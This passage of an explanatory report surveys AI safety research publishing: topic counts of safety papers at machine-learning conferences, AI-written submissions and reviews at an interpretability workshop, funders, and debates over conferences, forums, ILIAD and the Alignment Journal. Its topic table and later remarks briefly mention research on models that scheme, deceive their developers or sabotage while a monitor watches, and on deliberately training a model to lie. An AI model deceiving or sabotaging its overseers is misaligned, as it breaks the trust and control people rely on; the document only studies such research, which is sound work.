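The definition of AI safety is a bigger source of uncertainty. According to *How we define AI safety* by ETO, a Georgetown University group that tracks research trends, no authoritative definition exists, so ETO wrote its own. When adamShimi (2021) asked other alignment researchers for examples in *What are good alignment conference papers?*, only Dan H answered, listing 14 of his own papers. He classed one as alignment and the rest as robustness, monitoring or "foresight", which included tests of what language models know. Four of the 14 appeared at the three conferences in 2019, and the 2026 count includes nine safety papers in total for that year. Under his definition, the count would start higher and probably grow less steeply.

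### Topics of the accepted papers

| Topic | What researchers in it do | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer | 657 |
| Alignment training | Train models to pursue intended goals, for example by learning from people's ratings | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models withstand inputs designed to fool them | 298 |
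| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find its failures before others do | 286 |
| Safeguards | Build filters and refusals that prevent misuse | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise models on tasks that people can't easily check | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether models could help with, say, a cyberattack | 55 |
| Monitoring | Watch running systems for harmful behaviour | 53 |
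| Multi-agent safety | Study risks from AI systems that interact | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | Study models that mislead people or hide their goals | 34 |
| Agent foundations | Develop mathematical theories of how goal-directed agents reason and decide | 27 |
| Policy and governance | Study rules and institutions for AI | 26 |
| Control | Limit the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm | 9 |
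| Strategy and forecasting | Predict how AI will develop and plan for it | 8 |
| Model organisms | Deliberately give a model a dangerous trait in order to study it | 5 |
| Biorisk | Study how AI could contribute to biological attacks | 3 |
| AI welfare | Ask whether AI systems have interests that matter morally | 2 |

Interpretability and alignment training together make up almost half of the safety papers. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

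Counting each paper under only one topic can make a small topic look smaller than it is. If a team trains a model to lie and then tries to detect the lies from its internal workings, its paper covers model organisms, deception and interpretability but counts towards only one of them. People can also reasonably disagree about which topic a paper belongs to. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)*, by a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, classifies constitutional AI, in which a model critiques its own answers against written principles, as teaching models human-aligned objectives. Someone else might call it scalable oversight, because the model takes over work from human raters.

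Some control papers are probably also labeled as monitoring, since control researchers often have one model monitor another. But even if every monitoring paper were about control, control would have 62 papers, less than a tenth as many as interpretability, so mislabeling can't account for most of the gap.

### Why some topics are rare

Reviewers short of time may rely on benchmark scores, which would favour topics that produce them. The table partly fits this idea. Red-teaming papers can report how often their attack succeeds, while work on agent foundations usually ends in a definition or a theorem. But interpretability is the largest topic, even though researchers still argue about how to score an explanation. Control is among the smallest, and its experiments produce good numbers, such as how often a monitor catches a model's sabotage.

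A late start explains little by itself about why some topics are rare. Three quarters of all the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026, and only 215 are from before 2024, so a topic that began in 2024 would have missed less than a tenth of the total. A late start could matter more if new topics begin with few researchers and take years to attract others.

Agent foundations was one of the first topics alignment researchers worked on, so the shortage of papers on it can't be due to the topic being new. It was also one of the most active areas in 2022, according to *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022). Kirchner, Smith and colleagues compared arXiv preprints with posts on the Alignment Forum, a curated website where researchers publish without formal peer review. They used software to group articles with similar titles and opening text into five clusters,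 and chose a name for each cluster after looking at who had written most in it.

The largest cluster, "alignment foundations", had 988 articles, 31% of the total. Theoretical work, in which Kirchner and colleagues include governance and research on human values, tended to appear on the forum, and applied work on training agents and language models on arXiv. If theorists still prefer the forum, few of their results would reach a conference, whatever reviewers thought of them.

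The comparison with arXiv is especially useful because conference reviewers can't have kept theoretical papers off the site. Reviewers might have discouraged such papers indirectly, if researchers write formal papers mainly for conferences and don't bother when they expect a rejection. But Kirchner and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the forum is popular because researchers can exchange ideas there quickly.

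Kirchner and colleagues' counts exaggerate how much theory there was, because a forum post can be far shorter than a paper. They also included nearly everything on the forum but chose the arXiv papers by hand, starting from existing bibliographies. The number of arXiv papers seemed to drop after 2019, so they suspected they had missed some and trained a program to find more. With those papers added, the arXiv count rose as fast as the forum count. The missing papers would change the contrast between theory and applied work only if the hand search had missed one kind more often than the other. Kirchner and colleagues also acknowledge that the choice of five clusters was partly subjective.

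The small number of researchers is another explanation. The five most prolific authors in the alignment foundations cluster wrote 444 articles, or about 45% of the cluster if they never wrote together. A topic that depends this much on a few people will produce few conference papers if even two or three of them prefer to publish elsewhere.

Some research may never be written up as a paper, and conference reviewers can judge only the work that is. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers blog posts as well as papers, and its compilers tried to include early work that is hard to describe. But they say they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning things that someone could already write a paper about.

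### Comparing submissions with acceptances

The most direct test would compare the topics of the papers researchers submit with those of the papers conferences accept. This is possible for ICLR, which also publishes rejected papers. Someone could run the classifier from the 2026 count on all ICLR submissions and calculate an acceptance rate for each topic.

Suppose ICLR had accepted 9 papers on agent foundations out of 33 submissions. That is 27%, the same as the conference's overall acceptance rate in 2026, so the topic would be rare because few people submit papers on it. If the 9 had come from 120 submissions, the rate would be 7.5%, and rejection by reviewers would be the more likely reason for the topic's rarity. The reviewers might be right to reject the papers, though. ICLR publishes its reviews, so one could check whether reviewers had found errors or had just thought the question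 unimportant.

This test would work well for interpretability but poorly for the smallest topics. With 33 submissions, an observed rate of 27% is compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 42%. Control has nine accepted papers across all three conferences, so even a large bias would be hard to detect.

Conferences could also influence research even if the acceptance rate were normal, because theorists who expect a rejection may never submit, or may switch to a topic that reviewers like before writing anything. A survey could detect this by asking people who post theoretical work on the forum whether they considered a conference and why they decided against it. It would be better to follow researchers who move from the forum into doctoral programmes, where they need conference papers. If their topics changed soon after the move, and those of similar researchers who stayed outside did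 not, conferences would be a likely reason.

### Papers from outside the safety organisations

The researchers who made the 2026 count also searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had such a connection. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%, excluding 45 papers whose full text the researchers couldn't retrieve. They estimate that the search missed about a tenth of the affiliations, which would raise the share to only 17% or 18%. So most of the growth comes from authors with no visible tie to the organisations that built the field.

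The study concludes from its count that improving the quality and relevance of safety research would now be better than adding more papers and researchers. That may be good advice, but a count of papers doesn't measure quality, so it can't show that the papers from outside are worse.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* is more pessimistic. It covers a separate collection of close to 4,000 papers, most of them found by searching for papers that cited at least three of an initial 350. It argues that most of these papers are not substantive, and that the vast majority of published papers come from people who want citations and good academic jobs, not a lower risk of catastrophe.

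Summaries can't show why anyone wrote a paper. But if the author is right, papers by researchers outside the safety organisations should cluster in the topics that get accepted most easily, and papers by researchers with a safety funder should cover a wider range. The data from the 2026 count are public, so anyone can compare the two groups' topics. A difference would not settle the matter, because funders choose which topics to support, but the same mix in both groups would be evidence against the author's view.

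### AI-written interpretability and theory papers

Interpretability might also owe some of its lead to how easily people can now produce papers on it. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, a smaller meeting attached to the large conferences, received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, by the workshop's chairs Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), reports that the share of papers with a single author rose from 9% in 2024 to 24% in 2026. Single-author papers account for more than a quarter of the growth in submissions. The share of submissions whose first author had more than one submission that year rose from 6% to 19%.

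Arditi and colleagues ran every submission through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text a language model wrote. Papers by single authors and by repeat first authors scored higher than average. Reviewers accepted heavily flagged papers at a much lower rate, and more than 90% of spotlight papers had less than a quarter of their text flagged. Pangram's estimate is based on style, so it can't distinguish a careless author from a careful one who used a model to improve their English. Still, AI-written papers probably add more to submissions than to acceptances, and interpretability already led the conference count in 2023, before AI tools could do much of the work on a paper.

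Peer review may be becoming a weaker filter, because reviewers use AI too. In 2026, Pangram flagged the whole text of 17% of the workshop's reviews as AI-written. Arditi and colleagues found 24 heavily AI-written papers that had received both a clearly human review and a clearly AI-written one. The AI-written reviews scored these papers an average of 1.38 points higher. The sample is small and comes from one workshop, but because both kinds of review covered the same papers, the gap can't be explained by AI-using reviewers getting better papers. If the pattern holds at the main conferences, papers that read like a language model's output will have a growing advantage in acceptance.

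The problem extends beyond interpretability. A commenter on the analysis who works on *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal that covers the whole field, reported that its single-author submissions had grown 13-fold in a year. ICLR cites a post by the chairs of the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) about "theoryslop" and "slopterpretability" to support its view that AI systems have poor taste in research questions even when their answers are correct. If AI tools also make theoretical papers easy to write, agent foundations could gain papers without conferences becoming more welcoming to it.

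### Fellowships and funders

Fellowships and funders could also use conference papers as evidence that their money is well spent, and the 2026 count makes organisations easy to compare. MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, was the main organisation behind 48 of the safety papers. Mila, a research institute in Montreal, had 46 and Google DeepMind had 42. The order depends on how one assigns credit, as it does for individual researchers. When every organisation with an author or an acknowledgement gets credit, the large companies dominate, with Google DeepMind on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

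Among philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. These figures are weak evidence of which funder chooses better projects, because Open Philanthropy gives away far more money. Papers per dollar would be a fairer comparison, but it would still count a grant for policy work or to a theorist who publishes on forums as a failure.

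The same would be true of some of the work that MATS asks for. MATS expects its theory fellows to finish with a paper, a technical report, a conceptual write-up or a formal result, and only the paper could appear in a conference count. If funders compared fellowships by conference papers, MATS would have a reason to admit fewer theorists and more interpretability researchers, even if conference reviewers treated both topics fairly.

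## Arguments over where alignment researchers should publish

Some academics want funders to push alignment researchers outside universities into publishing at conferences. Others reply that this would take too much time away from research, or reward the wrong research. Both sides have argued mostly in online discussions and from their own experience, so much of what they claim is opinion.

### The case for conferences

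One computer scientist has written a condensed account of several conversations with alignment researchers who work outside universities and the large AI companies. When urged to write papers for machine-learning venues, the researchers said that it would take too much effort, that they didn't know how, and that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. The computer scientist replied that people they had never met might have useful expertise, and that the wider field was starting to take the risks of AI seriously. The computer scientist ends the account by suggesting that funders should pay these researchers only if they produce work that outsiders can read and assess.

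This is one person's memory of a few conversations, so it can't show how common these attitudes are. The recruitment argument is still reasonable, since a machine-learning researcher who has never visited the Alignment Forum may come across a paper at NeurIPS.

Supporters also value the outside check. One researcher who writes for both journals and forums says that reviewed work demands clearer thinking, and warns that people can easily believe they are making progress when a reviewer would quickly see that they are repeating older work. The NeurIPS experiments offer some support, because reviewers there were better at identifying poor papers than good ones. But reviewers can only recognise a repeat of work they know, and few conference reviewers know the older literature on subjects such as decision theory.

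The computer scientist also suggested, more cynically, that researchers avoid publishing because it makes them harder to compete with. Newcomers have to come to them, and more skilled people can't easily outdo them. Critics of this idea point out that forum posts are free to read, and that people who post an idea without a paper get less credit and risk losing it to someone else. They think most researchers avoid writing papers because they find academic writing tedious. That seems more likely for people who post their results publicly, but it wouldn't apply to those who share them only in private.

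### What publishing costs

An alignment researcher who works on neuroscience guessed that, for some people and projects, getting results into a conference would halve the research they do, or worse if it changed what they chose to work on. For example, a researcher who could post four results a year on a forum might finish only two as conference papers. The papers would then be worthwhile only if they made each result more than twice as useful, perhaps because more people build on it.

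However, she doesn't have to turn every result into a paper. In this example a paper takes as long as a new result, so she could produce three results a year and write up the best one, losing a quarter of her output instead of half. The lost output is therefore a strong argument against publishing everything at conferences, but a weaker one against publishing only the best work there.

Supporters of conferences reply that researchers who consider only their own interests will publish too little, because most of the benefit goes to readers. Opponents answer that papers also bring their authors jobs, grants and status, which is why academics split results across several papers and exaggerate how original the results are. Both could be right about different people, since a doctoral student has strong personal reasons to publish and a researcher whose donors read the forum has few.

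A funder's condition would therefore matter most to researchers of the second kind. Opponents ask what it would add, since thousands of people already depend on publications for their funding. Supporters reply that those people aren't paid to work on the right problems. This answer holds only if researchers would stay on the right problems once their pay depended on getting papers accepted. Requiring one paper every year or two would put less pressure on them than rewarding the number of papers, and a funder could accept a technical report instead of a conference paper.

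The researcher who works on neuroscience believes that blog posts and direct contact have made far more neuroscientists aware of their ideas than journal articles would have in the same time. A supporter of publishing replied that this researcher has a doctorate and is unusually active in approaching people, while a beginner without publications finds it harder to be taken seriously.

Preprints are a compromise that takes less work, but they still take some. Manheim and Garrabrant's paper on the variants of Goodhart's law grew out of a forum post. In a discussion about publishing, someone who worked on the paper said that it needed heavy rewriting but was clearly worth the effort. Others there reported that arXiv's moderators had rejected hastily reformatted posts.

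A funder could test whether strong forum posts are worth turning into papers by paying an editor to convert a random half of a set of them. If researchers outside alignment later built on the converted half much more often than the rest, that would be better evidence than anyone's impression of the benefits and drawbacks.

### Making safety measurable

Another argument for engaging with the conferences concerns how machine learning progresses. According to two advocates of practical safety research, the field moves quickly once someone has turned a goal into a number that researchers can compare. Scores let researchers notice small improvements, while human judgement is slow, expensive and noisy. The two advocates therefore think anyone who wants the field to work on a safety problem should begin by designing a good metric for it.

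They recommend working on a simplified version of the real problem. Their main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Methods that did well on it usually did well on other visual tasks, so researchers could improve computer vision in general by trying to raise one score.

They also argue that datasets and people outlast methods. Someone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique that would still be useful today, because deep learning replaced most methods of that time. But they could have built a dataset, or trained students who went on to train others.

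The history supports their argument for image recognition, but safety may be different. Researchers could check ImageNet results against other tasks, but nobody can yet check whether a test of a model's willingness to deceive its developers predicts how a much more capable model behaves. If conferences reward higher scores on such a test, authors may raise the scores without making models more honest, and researchers could take years to find out. Control experiments are easy to score, yet control papers are rare at the conferences, so having a metric doesn't guarantee interest either.

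### Work that doesn't fit

The organisers of ILIAD, a conference on theoretical alignment, argue in *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) that no academic journal or conference is well suited to conceptual, mathematically abstract and long-term alignment research. They think the safety research at machine-learning conferences heavily favours near-term problems that researchers can study by experiment. They concede that this is partly for good reasons, since capable models now make such experiments possible.

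The two advocates of measurement have almost the opposite complaint. They say that conference awards strongly favour theory papers, and that reviewers prefer complicated methods to simple ones that work. Both complaints could be true if the two sides mean different things by "theory". Conference reviewers are familiar with theorems about how quickly an algorithm learns, but may not be familiar with attempts to define what an agent is. Neither side gives acceptance rates by topic, so the claim that reviewers are biased against conceptual alignment work remains an opinion.

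The argument that conferences discourage some kinds of work is stronger for slow projects and negative results. Noisy reviewing favours several mediocre papers over one very good one, so counting acceptances discourages slow projects whatever reviewers think of the topic. NeurIPS's decision to recognise negative results as a type of contribution suggests that its organisers saw a problem with how reviewers had treated them.

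### Whether outside money would make it worse

If researchers do adapt to what funders reward, more money could change the field as well as enlarge it. One alignment researcher has argued that government funding would be worse than none, because politicians can't judge alignment research and would defer to expert consensus, which reflects the typical researcher rather than the best one. A huge sum would attract people whose projects have little to do with the real problem, and they would soon outnumber everyone else and decide which work was good. Good projects might still get money, but newcomers and funders could no longer find them among the rest.

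This researcher compares alignment to cancer research, where politicians spent heavily and clinical trials succeed less often than in other areas of medicine. But cancer may simply be harder to treat than other diseases. Running more trials can also produce more treatments despite a lower success rate. For example, 100 trials with a 10% success rate produce 10 treatments, while 1,000 trials with a 4% success rate produce 40. The comparison supports the argument only if the bad projects damage the good ones.

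Others in the discussion replied that private grantmakers also rely on superficial signs of quality. They pointed to France, which publicly funds many secure posts in mathematics and has won 13 Fields Medals by one participant's count, compared with 15 for the much larger United States. But France is a poor guide to what would happen in alignment, because mathematicians can check a proof, whereas an alignment paper may contain a valid proof about something that has no bearing on real AI systems.

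The argument about public money is also partly about AI development, which the researcher expects the money to speed up. Apart from that effect, the researcher is unsure whether the money would do harm overall, and is confident only that it would achieve less than a tenth of what one would expect for that amount.

Most safety papers at the main conferences already come from outside the safety organisations, though nobody has shown that they are worse. Funders who can't judge the work themselves could make weaker work more likely by treating conference acceptance as proof of quality, because the reviewers are typical researchers.

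### Forums have metrics too

Publishing only on forums wouldn't remove the pressure to please an audience. One commenter argues that the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, the larger discussion site connected to it, lack machine learning's standards of rigour, so writers benefit from inventing terms, using impressive mathematics that leads to no useful claim, and winning the approval of established researchers. The commenter's claim that trends and personalities influence which work the community values is based on hearsay.

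Kirchner and colleagues found that a few authors wrote much of the largest cluster of articles. This fits the argument, because a newcomer's reputation on those topics could depend on those authors' approval. But any small field would show the same concentration, whether or not its leaders had too much influence.

Readers also vote on forum posts, and the total appears beside the title. Among the posts that link to *Announcing ILIAD*, a postmortem of the alignment field had 322 points, while the organisers' account of how they reviewed and published nine papers had 78. The postmortem may well have deserved more readers, but the gap is weak evidence of which post was more accurate. A researcher who wanted points would learn to write about the state of the field instead of technical results that few people can follow.

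The commenter suggests that alignment researchers may resist such temptations because they consider their subject the most important in the world. But in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, methods got worse even though no lab was trying to raise its score. Forum writing could get worse in the same way if newcomers imitate the posts that do well, even if everyone is sincere.

### A trial at ILIAD

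The ILIAD organisers tried to combine the speed of a forum with the checking of a journal. About 120 people attended their first conference in 2024. The organisers published nine workshop papers from it, which took more than eight months instead of the two at most they had wanted. They had assigned reviews to the submitting authors at random, so people often judged work outside their expertise, and the organisers found it hard to apply a consistent standard.

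They had mainly doubted that enough people would submit, but enough did. This shows some demand for such a venue, but not that conferences had rejected the work, because authors could publish the same paper elsewhere before or afterwards.

For the 2025 conference, the organisers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, about $850 per paper in total. The initial reviews arrived promptly, but later replies to authors were slow. The organisers couldn't tell how much of the initial speed was due to the money rather than the conference deadline.

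### The Alignment Journal

Several people connected with ILIAD then set up a permanent journal, the Alignment Journal. Its founders say in their plans that machine-learning conferences overemphasise short-term capabilities and rely on rushed, poorly motivated reviewers, and that traditional journals are slow and unfamiliar with alignment. They also say that only the most popular work on forums usually gets thorough expert review.

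The editors of *The Alignment Journal* began with invited papers. On 22 October 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal that anyone could now submit. At that time, its website listed four papers under review, two of which had no reviewers, and none as published. One of the four is about Goodhart's law, specifically when an AI system that optimises an imperfect proxy for human values would cause a catastrophe.

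The Alignment Journal's acceptance rules are nearly the opposite of the preferences that critics see at conferences. The significance of a paper's main claim must not depend on any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The editors want more negative results, including impossibility proofs, refutations of published results and failed attempts at formalisation whose failure the authors can explain. They reject benchmark and dataset papers without review, as well as interpretability papers that report findings about a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish.

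The journal's rules therefore exclude much of the safety research that conferences accept, and some work fits neither venue. For example, a careful experiment showing that a popular safety method fails on current models could be too negative for a conference reviewer and too specific for the journal, unless the paper drew a general lesson from it. When the founders first announced the project, they had no plans to publish replications of experiments, though refutations are now welcome.

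Paying reviewers might produce better reviews than conferences get, but the payment becomes a target too. Before the launch, the founders proposed paying reviewers $100 plus $20 per page, twice that for an excellent review, and an extra $100 for each week a review came in ahead of a four-week deadline.

| Length of paper | Ordinary review, on time | Excellent review, on time | Ordinary review, three weeks early |
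|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pages | $200 | $400 | $500 |
| 10 pages | $300 | $600 | $600 |
| 20 pages | $500 | $1,000 | $800 |

For papers shorter than ten pages, a reviewer would earn more by being fast than by writing an excellent review. For longer papers, quality would earn more than speed, and a fast, excellent review would earn the most. The founders call the payment scheme an experiment and say they will change or abandon it if it has bad effects. They worry that reviewers will think favourable reviews earn more, that editors will overpay their friends, and that other academics will suspect researchers of pocketing charitable money. Some government employees and foreign students can't accept payment, so the founders plan to let reviewers give theirs to a charity.

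They consider about $3,000 per paper reasonable, compared with the $50,000 to $200,000 they estimate a typical American paper costs to produce. The scheme would be hard to copy at a large conference, since reviewing the 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS in 2026 at that rate would have cost about $92 million.

Each accepted paper will also appear with a summary by one of its reviewers, covering its strengths, its weaknesses and who might want to read it. In a trial at ILIAD, a reviewer of a decision theory paper warned that the theorems relied on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs disappointing, but still recommended it to people interested in how to evaluate decision theories. A hiring committee would learn much more from such a summary than from acceptance alone, and couldn't easily turn it into a score.

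Authors who dislike a reviewer's summary can withdraw their paper, which gives the reviewer a reason to soften the summary. The founders report very little conflict over summaries at ILIAD, but that could be because reviewers are polite or because they are fair. The founders also plan awards such as paper of the year, which a committee could count. They admit that if awards carry most of the prestige, editors will be awarding it less transparently, and authors will find those decisions harder to appeal.

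The founders warned at the outset that, if they ran the journal badly, it could become a bottleneck where researchers chase status. They promised to publish figures on how long reviews take, how much work reviewers do and how satisfied authors are. These figures would show if the journal was slow or unpleasant to deal with, but not if researchers were chasing status, since authors may be very satisfied with a prestigious venue that accepts their papers. The eight senior editors include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London as well as researchers from alignment organisations, which should make it harder for one small circle to decide what counts as good work.

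For now, too little prestige may be a bigger problem for the journal than too much. Authors can't publish the same paper in the journal and at a conference, so a doctoral student who chooses the journal gives up a publication that employers already recognise. The editors will consider a greatly expanded version of a conference paper, which lowers the risk but also lets the student count one project as two publications. Theorists with secure funding have less to lose and will probably be the first to submit.
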